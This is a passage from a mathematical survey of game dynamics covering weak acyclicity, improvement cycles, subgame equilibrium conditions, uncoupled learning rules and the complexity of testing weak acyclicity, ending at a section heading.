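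- *Some of the cycle is left.* Start there and follow the moves. They must stop at a profile where the player whose turn it is lacks the strategy they need. Nobody else wants to move, so this profile is an equilibrium. If player 4 can play only 0, for example, play stops when player 3 is alone, because player 4 cannot join.
- *None of the cycle is left.* Every profile then lies in the ring, where each player does best with the highest strategy they still have. The profile in which all of them use it is an equilibrium.

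The game has no ties, and every subgame has an equilibrium, yet most starting profiles lead to a cycle that play cannot leave. From the profile where nobody plays 1, every improvement leads directly to the cycle. If three players play 1, three players can gain by moving, and only one of those moves leads to the equilibrium. If a random draw picks the mover from the players who can gain, play from a random starting profile reaches the equilibrium with probability 1/6.

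The same design works for any larger number of players in a circle. It fails with three players because two neighbours playing 1 are only one change away from the equilibrium.

Fabrikant and colleagues also give a 3×3×3 game of this type, simpler than that of Yamamori and Takahashi. Each player chooses 0, 1 or 2, and everyone gets 5 at the equilibrium (1, 1, 1). Improving moves go around nine profiles:

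(0, 2, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 2) → (0, 0, 2) → (0, 0, 1) → (2, 0, 1) → (2, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 0) → (1, 2, 0) → (0, 2, 0)

At each profile on the cycle, the player about to move gets 4 and the others get 5. At all other profiles, each player gets the number of their own strategy. In every subgame that contains only part of the cycle, the cycle stops at an equilibrium, because a player who lacks the strategy needed for the next move may have a third strategy, but it gives them at most 2.

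A 2×4×4 game has a similar cycle of ten profiles. Adding strategies that always give lower payoffs than the existing ones extends each example to larger games. This completes the classification, because every three-player game in which each player has at least two strategies has size 2×2×M or 2×3×M, or is at least as large as 2×4×4 or 3×3×3.

The table shows whether each condition guarantees weak acyclicity. Where it does, it also guarantees it under best response.

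| Size | An equilibrium in the whole game | One or more in every subgame, ties allowed | One or more in every subgame, no ties | Exactly one in every subgame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×M | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two players, three or more strategies each | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2×2×2 | only without ties | no | yes | yes |
| 2×2×M and 2×3×M, with M at least 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 2×4×4, 3×3×3 and larger | no | no | no | yes |
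| Four or more players | no | no | no | yes |

### Exactly one equilibrium in every subgame

The last column shows the main theorem of Fabrikant and colleagues, which states that if every subgame of a finite game has exactly one pure equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic under best response. The condition rules out ties, because if a player were indifferent between two strategies against the same play by the others, the subgame consisting of those two profiles would have two equilibria.

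The proof is by induction on the size of the game. A game with one profile is trivially weakly acyclic. Take a game *G* with exactly one equilibrium in every subgame, and suppose that all its smaller subgames are weakly acyclic under best response. Let *e* be the equilibrium of *G* and *s* any profile. Call a profile reachable if some best-response path in *G* leads to it from *s*. Let *H* be the subgame containing only the strategies used in reachable profiles.

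*Case 1: H contains e.* Let *j* be any player with at least two strategies in *G*. Since *H* contains *e*, there is a reachable profile *t* in which *j* plays the same strategy as in *e*. Fixing *j*'s strategy there gives a smaller subgame that contains *e*. The profile *e* is still an equilibrium of this subgame, so it is the only one. By assumption, a best-response path in the smaller subgame leads from *t* to *e*. Only the other players move along this path, and they have all their strategies from *G*, so their moves are also best responses in *G*. Play can therefore go from *s* to *t* and on to *e*.

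*Case 2: H does not contain e.* Then *H* is smaller than *G*, so a best-response path in *H* leads from *s* to *h*, the one equilibrium of *H*. At a reachable profile, every best response in *G* leads to another reachable profile and so uses a strategy in *H*. Players at reachable profiles therefore have the same best responses in *H* as in *G*, so the path is also a best-response path in *G* and *h* is reachable. Since *h* is not *e*, some player at *h* can gain in *G*, and that player's best response uses a strategy in *H*. So *h* is not an equilibrium of *H*, which is a contradiction.

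Milchtaich illustrates the theorem with a 2×2×2 game that has an improvement cycle and that players cannot solve by deleting strategies that are never a best response. Any 2×2×2 game with an improvement cycle and exactly one equilibrium in every subgame has the following improving moves, up to renaming the players and strategies. Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses 0 or 1. Each prefers 1 unless the player before them plays 0 and the player after them plays 1.

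| Profile | Move that continues the cycle | Other player who could move |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | player 2 to 1 | none |
| (1, 1, 0) | player 1 to 0 | player 3, to equilibrium |
| (0, 1, 0) | player 3 to 1 | none |
| (0, 1, 1) | player 2 to 0 | player 1, to equilibrium |
| (0, 0, 1) | player 1 to 1 | none |
| (1, 0, 1) | player 3 to 0 | player 2, to equilibrium |

Every player wants to switch at (0, 0, 0), and none does at (1, 1, 1), the equilibrium. From (0, 1, 0), the path in the proof keeps player 2 at 1, the equilibrium strategy, while player 3 and then player 1 switch to 1, which reaches the equilibrium. The number of players who choose 1 is a weak potential for this game.

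The condition is sufficient but not necessary for weak acyclicity. For example, the game in which three players in a ring each want to match the player before them is weakly acyclic, although it has two equilibria, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

### Why extra equilibria can hurt

Additional equilibria in the subgames don't necessarily give play more places to settle, because a player may leave a subgame's equilibrium once all strategies are available again.

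In the four-player game, suppose only player 2 plays 1. Player 2 also plays 1 in the equilibrium of the whole game, so the proof would fix that strategy and let the others move. Player 3 switches to 1, and then nobody but player 2 wants to move. The subgame in which player 2 must play 1 has two equilibria, one where everyone plays 1 and one where only players 2 and 3 do. Play has stopped at the second, which is not an equilibrium of the whole game. Once player 2 is free to move again, player 2 stops playing 1, and the same thing happens with player 3 in player 2's place. If the subgame had only one equilibrium, the others could not have settled anywhere else.

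A few extra equilibria are enough to cause this. The four-player game has 81 subgames, because each player can have both strategies, only 0 or only 1. Of these, 71 have exactly one equilibrium and 10 have two. Requiring every subgame to have one or two equilibria is therefore too weak to guarantee weak acyclicity, even without ties.

### Testing the condition

Fabrikant and colleagues left three questions open: whether one can efficiently test that every subgame has exactly one equilibrium, whether a condition between "at least one" and "exactly one" also suffices, and whether other conditions would be easier to use in practice.

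Mathematicians had been studying the first question in another form. If each player has two strategies and there are no ties, the profiles are the corners of a cube with one dimension per player, and the subgames are its faces. A unique sink orientation assigns an arrow to each edge so that every face has exactly one corner with no arrow leaving it within that face. *Pseudo Unique Sink Orientations* (Bosshard and Gärtner, 2017) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Stickney and Watson and describes it as an abstract model of linear programming, where some algorithms follow improving edges until none is left.

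Szabó and Welzl showed that every subgame has exactly one equilibrium if and only if, for any two profiles, some player whose action differs between them wants to switch at one but not the other. Matching pennies fails this condition at (H, H) and (T, T), because the column player wants to switch at both and the row player at neither.

Bosshard and Gärtner proved that if some subgame does not have exactly one equilibrium, then in a smallest such subgame, exactly the same players want to switch at any two opposite corners. It is therefore enough to compare one pair of opposite corners in each subgame. With ten players, this takes 58,025 comparisons instead of 523,776. The test is efficient for a game given as a full payoff table, which has 1,024 profiles in this case.

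Games with many players are usually described briefly, for example by a formula for the payoffs. *The Complexity of Recognizing Unique Sink Orientations* (Gärtner and Thomas, 2015) shows that the recognition problem is coNP-complete when the game is given as a circuit that computes which players want to switch at each profile. A game that fails therefore always has a short proof of failure, in this case a pair of profiles, but a fast general method for finding such a proof is unlikely to exist.

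A simple construction shows why the subgame condition is hard to test for games. Each variable of a logical formula is assigned to a player who always prefers 1. Two more players play matching pennies if the variables' values make the formula true, and otherwise also prefer 1. If no values make the formula true, every player has a strategy that is always better, so each subgame has exactly one equilibrium. If some values make it true, fixing them leaves a subgame of matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. Any test for the subgame condition would therefore decide whether a formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. Testing weak acyclicity itself is thought to be harder still, since it is PSPACE-complete for several kinds of briefly described games.

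### Conditions between "some" and "exactly one"

Iimura (2017), in *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players*, found a condition that allows several equilibria. It requires every subgame to have a strong solution, a concept from Nash's 1951 paper. A game has a strong solution if it meets three requirements:

- It has at least one equilibrium.
- Equilibria are interchangeable, so if each player takes their strategy from any one of the equilibria, the result is again an equilibrium.
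- If a player at an equilibrium switches to an equally good strategy, the new profile is also an equilibrium.

Every game that meets this condition is weakly acyclic under best response. The proof uses the same two cases. In the first case, play may settle at a different equilibrium of the subgame in which player *j* cannot move. The second and third requirements then ensure that this profile is also an equilibrium of the whole game.

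Iimura's condition applies to unilaterally competitive games, in which any change of strategy that raises the mover's payoff lowers everyone else's, and any change that lowers it raises everyone else's. Matching pennies is a two-player example with no pure equilibrium, but every finite game of this kind with three or more players is weakly acyclic under best response.

A path to equilibrium can be found by holding one player's strategy fixed while the others make improving moves. Each of their gains is a loss to the held player, so their moves lower that player's payoff until they stop. The held player then makes a best response, and the others settle again. Iimura proves that with at least three players, the held player's payoff is higher each time the others settle than it was the time before, so the process ends at an equilibrium. In matching pennies the process does not reach one, because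 the row player gets 0 after every reply by the column player.

Iimura takes this example from a 1999 paper by De Wolf. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks l or r, and player 3 picks A or B:

| | l, A | r, A | l, B | r, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | 2, 2, 2 | 7, 1, 3 | 3, 7, 1 | 6, 0, 4 |
| **d** | 1, 3, 7 | 0, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 0 | 5, 5, 5 |

If u, l and A stand for 1 and the other strategies for 0, the arrows are the same as in the cube above. Each player gains by deviating alone from the profile that gives all three a payoff of 5, and the only equilibrium gives them 2 each.

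Fabrikant and colleagues asked for an intermediate condition for games without ties, and Iimura's condition does not provide one. If such a game had two interchangeable equilibria, a player whose strategy differs between them could switch from one strategy to the other, and the result would still be an equilibrium. The two strategies would then be equally good against the same play by the others, which is a tie. Without ties, a strong solution in every subgame is therefore the same as exactly one equilibrium in every subgame. Milchtaich's 2026 account of sufficient conditions includes the theorem for exactly one equilibrium and mentions that at least one is not enough, but gives no intermediate condition. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that weaker conditions suffice if dissatisfied players may switch to any strategy.

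Zhao and Chai (2024), in *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications*, partly answer the question about usable conditions. Their main result concerns games with infinitely many strategies, such as all prices in an interval, and relies on better-reply security, a property Reny introduced to prove that equilibria exist when payoffs can jump. Suppose a sequence of profiles approaches a profile that is not an equilibrium, and the players' payoffs along the sequence approach some limits. The game is better-reply secure if, in every such case, some player has a strategy that guarantees more than their limiting payoff, even if the others deviate slightly from the limiting profile. All games with continuous payoffs are better-reply secure.

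Zhao and Chai state that a better-reply secure game is weakly acyclic if it meets three further conditions:

- The strategy sets are compact and convex, as a closed interval is.
- Payoffs are bounded, and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own strategy, so it never dips between two strategies below the payoffs of both.
- No improvement path comes arbitrarily close to every point of some region of the strategy space.

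The last condition is about the paths themselves, so checking it requires knowing how play moves. The result also doesn't apply to finite games, because a finite set with two or more strategies is not convex. Zhao and Chai's more general condition, which covers finite games, requires every chain of profiles linked by improvement paths to lead to a profile that lies on none of the chain's cycles. In a finite game, this holds exactly when there is no trap, so the condition restates weak acyclicity and is no easier to check.

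## 2003–2014: Rules in which players know only their own payoffs

Players can leave a trap if they sometimes make moves that are not improvements. In the 3×3 game where (T, L) gives both players 9 and play cycles in the opposite corner, a column player who tried L at random would move play out of that corner. The row player could then gain by choosing T, which would bring play to the equilibrium. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell asked whether some rule that allows such moves reaches an equilibrium in every game that has one.

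The papers in this section consider only uncoupled rules, which cannot use the other players' payoffs. Players who knew all the payoffs could work out an equilibrium and play it immediately. Under an uncoupled rule, each player can check only whether they want to change their own action, so no player can recognise an equilibrium.

The answer depends on recall, the number of past periods that the rule may use. With one period of recall, players react only to the last profile. Hart and Mas-Colell also kept the rule the same in every period, because otherwise players could use the first periods to signal their payoffs to one another through their choices, which would defeat the restriction that they know only their own.

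### Smooth adjustment without chance

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who choose their strategies with certain probabilities and adjust these probabilities smoothly over time. If a game has one equilibrium, a rule that may use everyone's payoffs can move all players straight towards it. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even within a small family of similar games with one equilibrium each.

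Their example builds on a game that James Jordan published in 1993. Three players sit in a ring and choose A or B, and each wants to differ from the next player. Player *i* gets a(i) for playing A against B, 1 for playing B against A, and 0 for a match, where a(1), a(2) and a(3) are all close to 1. The game has no pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, each player's probabilities leave the player before them indifferent, so player 1 plays A with probability

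x(1) = a(3) / (a(3) + 1)

The probability x(1) that player 1 plays A depends on player 3's payoff and not on player 1's own. If a(1), a(2) and a(3) all equal 1, each player plays A with probability 1/2. If a(3) rises to 1.1, x(1) rises to 0.524 and the other two probabilities stay at 1/2.

Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule makes player 1 behave the same way in both. When the others play 1/2, player 1 must therefore stay put at both 1/2 and 0.524, and by the same reasoning at every probability near 1/2. If player 1 moves slightly away from 1/2 while the others stay there, the rule does not return player 1 to 1/2. The same is true of players 2 and 3.

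Near the equilibrium, a 3×3 matrix describes the adjustment. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the speed at which player *i*'s probability changes per unit of drift in player *j*'s. The diagonal entries, which give each player's reaction to their own drift, are all 0. Hart and Mas-Colell require small drifts to die out at a steady rate, which means that all eigenvalues of the matrix have negative real parts, so their sum is negative. This is impossible here because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 0. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* takes up the same construction in a 2026 study of quantum players.

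Hart and Mas-Colell's proof does not assume that players pursue higher payoffs. Earlier authors had shown that particular payoff-improving rules fail to converge, and Hart and Mas-Colell traced these failures to what the players know. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves another impossibility result for game dynamics without assuming uncoupledness.

### Who must stand still

Randomization makes the task easier because players can choose at random until they reach an equilibrium and then stop, but no single player knows when to stop. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied this problem for players who move simultaneously in each period. They proved that no uncoupled rule with one period of recall almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

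Suppose some rule succeeds in every game with unique best responses, and player 1 is at a best response in the current profile. Consider a second game in which player 1's payoffs are the same but each of the others does best with their current strategy, whatever anyone else does. In the second game the current profile is the only pure equilibrium, so play must eventually stay there forever. With one period of recall, player 1 reacts to this profile the same way every time, so if there were any chance of player 1 moving away, play would keep leaving the equilibrium. Player 1 must therefore keep the same strategy in the second game, and also in the original one, because player 1 cannot tell the two games apart.

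A player who is not at a best response must move with positive probability. Otherwise play would get stuck at any profile where only that player wants to move.

These two facts are enough to defeat every such rule in the following game. Each of three players chooses A, B or C:

| Who plays C | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| nobody | 4 for a player who differs from the player before them in the ring, 0 for one who matches |
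| one player | 1 for that player; 3 each for the other two if they differ, 2 each if they match |
| two players | 0 each |
| everyone | 6 each |

Every best response is unique, and the only pure equilibrium is (C, C, C). Suppose play starts at (A, B, A). Player 1 matches player 3 and gets 0, while players 2 and 3 get 4 and must stand still. Player 1 has three options:

- *Stay at A.* Nothing changes.
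- *Move to B.* At (B, B, A), player 2 matches player 1 and is now the only one who may move.
- *Move to C.* At (C, B, A), players 2 and 3 differ from each other and get 3 each, the most they can get against C. Player 1 gets 1 and is again the only one who may move.

Play can therefore visit only twelve profiles: the six with A and B but no C, and the six with one each of A, B and C. At each of them exactly one player wants to move. To reach (C, C, C), a second player would have to choose C while the first still plays it, but whenever one player is playing C, the other two don't want to move. Since they know only their own payoffs, they can't tell whether the profile is an equilibrium.

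Play does not come close to a mixed-strategy equilibrium either. The game has two, and both give positive probability to (A, A, A) and (B, B, B), which play never reaches from this start.

With ties, two players are enough for the same failure:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (C, C), and in every cell at least one player is playing a best response. If the column player chooses C while the row player is at A, the row player gets 1 from any strategy. Knowing only their own payoffs, the row player can't rule out that (A, C) is the only equilibrium, which it would be if the column player received 2 at both (A, C) and (C, A), so the row player must stay at A. The same holds with the roles reversed, so play never reaches (C, C) from any other cell.

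### Stay or randomize

In Hart and Mas-Colell's positive result for one period of recall, a player who is at a best response stays there, and any other player picks one of their strategies uniformly at random. In a two-player game with unique best responses, this rule reaches a pure equilibrium from any starting profile if the game has one.

Let (*r*, *c*) be an equilibrium and suppose that the column player is currently dissatisfied. With positive probability, the column player picks *c* while the row player keeps the old row, either by standing still or by drawing it again. If the old row is not *r*, the row player is dissatisfied, because *r* is the only best response to *c*, and with positive probability picks *r* while the column player keeps *c*. The players can therefore reach an equilibrium within two periods from any starting point, and since this chance recurs until they reach one,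 they eventually do.

In the 3×3 game with the payoff of 9, each cell of the corner has one dissatisfied player, who leaves the corner with probability 1/3 each period. Outside the corner, both players are dissatisfied until they reach the equilibrium, which each draw does with probability 1/9. Play that starts in the corner takes 24 periods on average to reach the equilibrium.

Whenever a rule with one period of recall guarantees reaching an equilibrium, stay-or-randomize does too. Under any successful rule, players at a best response keep their strategies, as they do under stay-or-randomize. Any strategy a dissatisfied player might pick under the successful rule, they might also pick under stay-or-randomize, so every path possible under the first is possible under the second. A successful rule has a path to an equilibrium from every profile, so stay-or-randomize has one too and reaches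 an equilibrium with probability 1.

The comparison applies to a class of games, such as all 3×3×3 games with unique best responses. Another rule may do much better in a single game. For example, "always play C" solves the three-player game above but fails in most others.

It succeeds because it lets players choose bad strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that even forbidding players only their currently worst strategy rules out convergence to equilibrium in general. In Jordan's ring, each player has two strategies, so this restriction forces players to best respond, and play never settles.

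### The boundary by size of game

In *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) determined the game sizes for which some uncoupled rule with one period of recall succeeds. They only had to test stay-or-randomize, because it does at least as well as any other such rule.

| Size | Succeeds in all games with a pure equilibrium | Succeeds if best responses are unique |
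|---|---|---|
| Two players, one with two strategies | yes | yes |
| Two players, three or more strategies each | no | yes |
| Three players, at least one with two strategies | no | yes |
| Three players, three or more strategies each | no | no |
| Four or more players | no | no |

*Two players, one with two strategies.* Suppose the row player has two rows, and call a row good if it contains an equilibrium. If the row player is at a best response in a good row, either the column player is also at a best response and the profile is an equilibrium, or the column player is dissatisfied and may move to the equilibrium column. If the row player is at a best response in a row that is not good, the column player must be dissatisfied and may move to a best response. The new profile cannot be an equilibrium, so the row player is now dissatisfied and may switch to the other row, which is good and where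 they are at a best response. If the row player is dissatisfied in a good row, they may switch, which leads to one of the earlier cases. The argument relies on the row player having only two rows, which makes any switch by a dissatisfied row player a best response.

When payoffs can tie, the rule can fail to reach a pure equilibrium even in a 2×2×2 game. Suppose player 3 chooses In or Out. Under In, players 1 and 2 each prefer strategy 1 whatever the other does, and under Out they play matching pennies. Player 3 prefers Out unless both others play 1, in which case player 3 is indifferent. The only pure equilibrium is (1, 1, In), but if player 3 starts at Out, play never reaches it, because Out is always a best response and player 3 never moves.

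Having more strategies or more players does not make the task easier in the class of all games. Players in a smaller game can use a rule for a larger one by pretending to play the larger game. If it has one more player, they imagine someone who never wants to move. If it has one more strategy, they treat the last strategy as two, and when someone plays it, each player guesses at random which of the two was meant. So a rule that worked for the larger size would give one for the smaller size. Every size other than 2×*k* is at least as large as 3×3 or 2×2×2, so no rule works there either.

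*Three players with unique best responses.* Suppose player 3 has two strategies. While player 3's strategy is fixed, players 1 and 2 face a two-player game. Jaggard and colleagues show that if neither of them has a strategy that is always best in this game, stay-or-randomize can take the pair from any profile that is not an equilibrium of the two-player game to every other profile. If the two players have *k* and *l* strategies, at least one of them is at a best response in at most *k* + *l* profiles. The pair can reach more than *k* + *l* profiles, so at some reachable profile neither is at a best response, and the next draw can take them to any profile.

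The pair therefore behaves much like one player with *kl* strategies facing an opponent with two. The result for 2×*k* games, which allows ties, then gives a path to an equilibrium. Jaggard and colleagues separately treat the cases in which one of the pair has an always-best strategy.

With four players, the rule can fail even when each player has only two strategies. Suppose player 1 wants to match player 2, and players 3 and 4 want to match each other. Player 2 wants to match player 1, unless players 3 and 4 both play 1, in which case player 2 wants to differ. The equilibria are (1, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 2). If play starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), players 3 and 4 already match and never move, while players 1 and 2 keep switching forever. The rule also fails in the four-player circle with the ring of low payoffs, because at each profile of its cycle one player wants to move, and that player has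 only one alternative.

Stay-or-randomize can still reach an equilibrium in some games where better responses get trapped. Fabrikant and colleagues' 2×4×4 game has no ties and a pure equilibrium in every subgame, yet better responses can never leave its cycle of ten profiles. Stay-or-randomize does leave it, because one of the three players has only two strategies. The rule also escapes the trap in their 3×3×3 game, although no general guarantee covers games of that size. At (0, 2, 0), player 2 wants to move and may pick 0 instead of the improving strategy 1. At (0, 0, 0), all three players want to move, so they all randomize and reach the equilibrium (1, 1, 1) with probability 1/27.

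The impossibility results are about guarantees that must hold for every game of a given size. Johnston and colleagues show that simple rules fail in only a small fraction of games that have many players, no payoff ties and a pure equilibrium.

### One more period is enough

With two periods of recall, Hart and Mas-Colell need no restriction on the game. Their rule has two parts:

- If the last two profiles were identical and a player's strategy in them was a best response, the player repeats it.
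- In all other cases, the player picks a strategy at random.

When a profile is played twice in a row, the players test it. If it is an equilibrium, everyone repeats it and play stays there. If not, someone is dissatisfied and may move, and after such a move all players choose at random again. There is then a positive probability that they play an equilibrium and repeat it in the next period. From any situation, the players can therefore settle at an equilibrium within three periods.

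The argument that players at a best response must stay put now applies only at profiles that have just occurred twice in a row. In the 3×3×3 game above, players who see (A, B, A) once all draw their actions at random, so they can reach (C, C, C). This takes about 775 periods on average, because they must draw that one profile out of 27 twice in a row. The rule is guaranteed to converge in every game with a pure equilibrium, but it is little more than a random search.

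Aniol Llorente pointed out to Hart and Mas-Colell that one player may use one period of recall if all the others use two. The 3×3 game with ties shows that convergence can fail if two players use only one period.

Players need much less memory if they can choose what to remember. In a 3×3×3 game, a rule with two periods of recall has to distinguish 27 × 27 = 729 situations. Babichenko's *Uncoupled automata and pure Nash equilibria* (2010) instead gives each player a small number of internal states, which may record anything. With three or more players, it is enough for each to have twice as many states as strategies, or six states in a 3×3×3 game. If every player has fewer, the rule must fail in some game.

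In Babichenko's rule each strategy comes in two versions, labelled 0 and 1. The label is correct if it is 1 when the next player in the ring uses their first strategy and 0 otherwise. A player stays only if their strategy is a best response and its label is correct. A player who is already playing a best response may therefore still move, so one player who keeps moving can cause the others to move too. Every equilibrium has a set of correct labels, so play can still stop there. With two players, it is enough to give one of them an extra state in which they try strategies at random, including some against which the opponent's current strategy does badly.

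For games without a pure equilibrium, Hart and Mas-Colell have players repeat a sequence of profiles instead of a single one. With enough recall, the long-run frequencies of play come close to a mixed equilibrium in every finite game. No fixed length of recall guarantees that the players' probabilities in each period also come close to an equilibrium, but a finite memory that can retain older periods can guarantee this.

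### Rules without chance

If players may not randomize, one period of recall is not enough to guarantee convergence. In the matching game with two players and two strategies each, a dissatisfied player has only one way to move, so players who start with a mismatch both keep switching and never match. Jaggard and colleagues extend this result to games of every size.

With three periods of recall, they give a rule without chance that finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The players agree in advance on a circular list of all profiles and test them one after another:

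1. If the last two profiles are identical, each player tests the repeated profile. A player at a best response stays, and any other player moves to one.
2. If the two profiles before the last one are identical but the last one differs, somebody rejected the repeated profile. Everyone moves to its successor on the list.
3. Otherwise, everyone repeats the last profile, which makes it the next candidate.

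Suppose that the list for the matching game is (L, L), (L, R), (R, L), (R, R) and that the players have just played (L, R) twice:

| What the players do | Next profile |
|---|---|
| test (L, R): both want to switch | (R, L) |
| reject (L, R) and go to its successor | (R, L) |
| test (R, L): both want to switch | (L, R) |
| reject (R, L) and go to its successor | (R, R) |
| repeat the last profile | (R, R) |
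| test (R, R): nobody wants to switch | (R, R) |

Each candidate takes at most three periods. In the 3×3×3 game, the players find the equilibrium (C, C, C) after at most 80 periods, compared with an average of about 775 with random search. They have to agree on the list beforehand, which the random rule does not require.

Two periods of recall are enough if every player has at least four strategies. Each player arranges their strategies in a circle, and the players use the direction of the last change as a signal. If everyone has moved zero, one or two steps forward, they test the new profile, and a dissatisfied player responds by moving one step back. If everyone has moved zero or one step back, and at least one player has moved, they go on to the successor of the profile they just rejected. With only three strategies, two steps forward are the same as one step back, so the players could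 not tell a test from a rejection.

This leaves games in which at least one player has only two or three strategies. Jaggard and colleagues conjectured that for at least one such size, no deterministic rule with two periods of recall can succeed in all games of that size. The conjecture still appears to be open.

### Players who see only their own payoffs

All these rules assume that players see what the others do and know their own payoff for every profile. Under a completely uncoupled rule, such as Marden and colleagues' simple experimentation rule, players lack this information and cannot tell whether they are at a best response without trying other strategies. They can never safely stop experimenting, because another player's move may raise the payoff of a strategy they are not using without changing their current payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore expected that such players could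 at most be at an equilibrium with high probability.

Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. But for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone, Babichenko constructed a completely uncoupled rule that converges almost surely. In a 2010 working paper with the same title, Babichenko also showed that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can make even the share of periods spent at a pure equilibrium tend to 1 in almost all games that have one.

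A rule can still push this share as close to 1 as its designer likes. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, proposed one in which each player has a usual strategy, an expected payoff and one of four moods:

- *Content.* The player repeats the usual strategy but occasionally tries another, and adopts it if it pays more than expected.
- *Hopeful.* The player's payoff went up because of somebody else. If it stays up for another period, the player becomes content and expects the higher payoff.
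- *Watchful.* The player's payoff went down because of somebody else. If it stays down for another period, the player becomes discontent.
- *Discontent.* The player picks strategies at random and in each period has some chance of settling for the current strategy and payoff.

As under Marden and colleagues' rule, leaving an equilibrium for good takes at least two experiments. After a single experiment, other players may become hopeful or watchful for a period, but their old payoffs return and they become content again. From any other state, play can reach an equilibrium through steps that each need at most one experiment, so when experiments are rare, play spends nearly all its time at equilibria.

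Players can escape traps by becoming discontent. In the 3×3 game with the payoff of 9, suppose both players are content at (M, C), where they get 2 and 1. The column player tries R, gets 2 and adopts R, which cuts the row player's payoff to 1. After two disappointing periods the row player is discontent and starts choosing at random. This can in turn hurt the column player for two periods, for instance if the row player chooses T, and make the column player discontent too. Once both are discontent, they play (T, L) with probability 1/9 in each period and may settle there. The guarantee for Marden and colleagues' simpler rule, which has no moods, covers only weakly acyclic games.

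With more players, discontent has to spread from one to the next. If the discontent players' random choices lower another player's payoff for two periods, that player becomes discontent too. If their choices can only raise it, they may by chance keep it high for two periods, so that the player comes to expect more. When they return to their earlier choices, the player is disappointed with the old payoff.

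Young's theorem therefore requires that every group that leaves out at least one player can affect the payoff of someone outside it. Games without payoff ties always satisfy this condition. If the condition holds and the game has a pure equilibrium, the share of time that play spends at a pure equilibrium can be made as close to 100% as desired by making experiments rare enough. The theorem does not need the condition for two-player games.

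With three players, the rule can fail when payoffs are tied. Suppose that player 3 always gets the same payoff, and that the other two have an equilibrium when player 3 plays the first of two strategies but cycle when player 3 plays the second. If player 3 starts out content with the second strategy, it never adopts the first, because experimenting never raises its payoff and the others' moves never lower it. The other two therefore never settle.

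## 2004–2013: How hard weak acyclicity is to test and how long convergence takes

In a weakly acyclic game, players who improve at random reach an equilibrium without more elaborate rules for escaping traps. Relying on this requires knowing whether the game is weakly acyclic and how long the improvements will take. For games with many players, a fast general test is unlikely to exist, and even the shortest improvement path to an equilibrium can be far too long to follow.

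### Testing with the full payoff table

A direct test starts at the pure equilibria, follows the arrows of the better-response graph backwards and marks every profile it reaches. The marked profiles are exactly those with an improvement path to an equilibrium, so the game is weakly acyclic if every profile is marked. The test follows each arrow only once.

With 20 players and two strategies each, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 profiles, and the payoff table holds 20 numbers for each, almost 21 million in total. If there are no ties, the graph has 20 × 2^20 / 2 = 10,485,760 arrows. A laptop can handle this in seconds. With 40 players, the table would have about 44 trillion numbers.

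When players have many strategies, most of the arrows are redundant. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) sort each player's strategies by payoff against each combination of the others' strategies. In a game without ties, they then need only the arrow from each strategy to the next better one, because a chain of these arrows replaces every longer jump. With three players and 100 strategies each, this cuts the number of arrows from 148.5 million to 2.97 million.

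### Games with a short description

Games with many players are usually specified by a short description instead of a table. In a graphical game, for example, each player's payoff depends only on the choices of a few neighbours. If 100 players each have two strategies and three neighbours, 1,600 payoffs describe the game, but it has about 10^30 profiles, far too many to mark.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes. Testing weak acyclicity is in PSPACE because a search can take the profiles one at a time, look for an improvement path from each, and store only its current position on the path. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem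 in the class, including the NP-complete ones, so researchers do not expect such a method to exist.

Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2008) began this line of work with *The complexity of game dynamics*. They showed that for graphical games and a model of Internet routing, it is PSPACE-hard to tell whether a given profile belongs to any sink equilibrium, which is either a single pure equilibrium or a trap. In *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) proved that deciding whether a game has a trap is PSPACE-complete for several kinds of games, including congestion games in which players have different weights or different payoff functions. A game without a trap is weakly acyclic, so testing for a trap also tests for weak acyclicity.

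| Question | With the full payoff table | With a short description |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a pure equilibrium? | fast | NP-complete for many kinds of games |
| Does every subgame have exactly one? | fast | coNP-complete if a circuit describes the players' wishes to switch |
| Is the game weakly acyclic? | fast | PSPACE-complete for several kinds of games |

A pure equilibrium is itself a short proof that a game has one, and a pair of profiles can prove that some subgame does not have exactly one equilibrium. But Fabrikant and colleagues point out that, unless NP equals PSPACE, one can't expect a short proof that a game is weakly acyclic, or that it isn't.

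Weak acyclicity can be hard to test even where equilibria are easy to find. In an anonymous game, payoffs depend only on how many players choose each strategy. If the number of strategies is fixed, a computer can quickly tell whether such a game has a pure equilibrium, but Mirrokni and Skopalik proved that detecting a trap is still PSPACE-hard.

### A congestion game that runs a program

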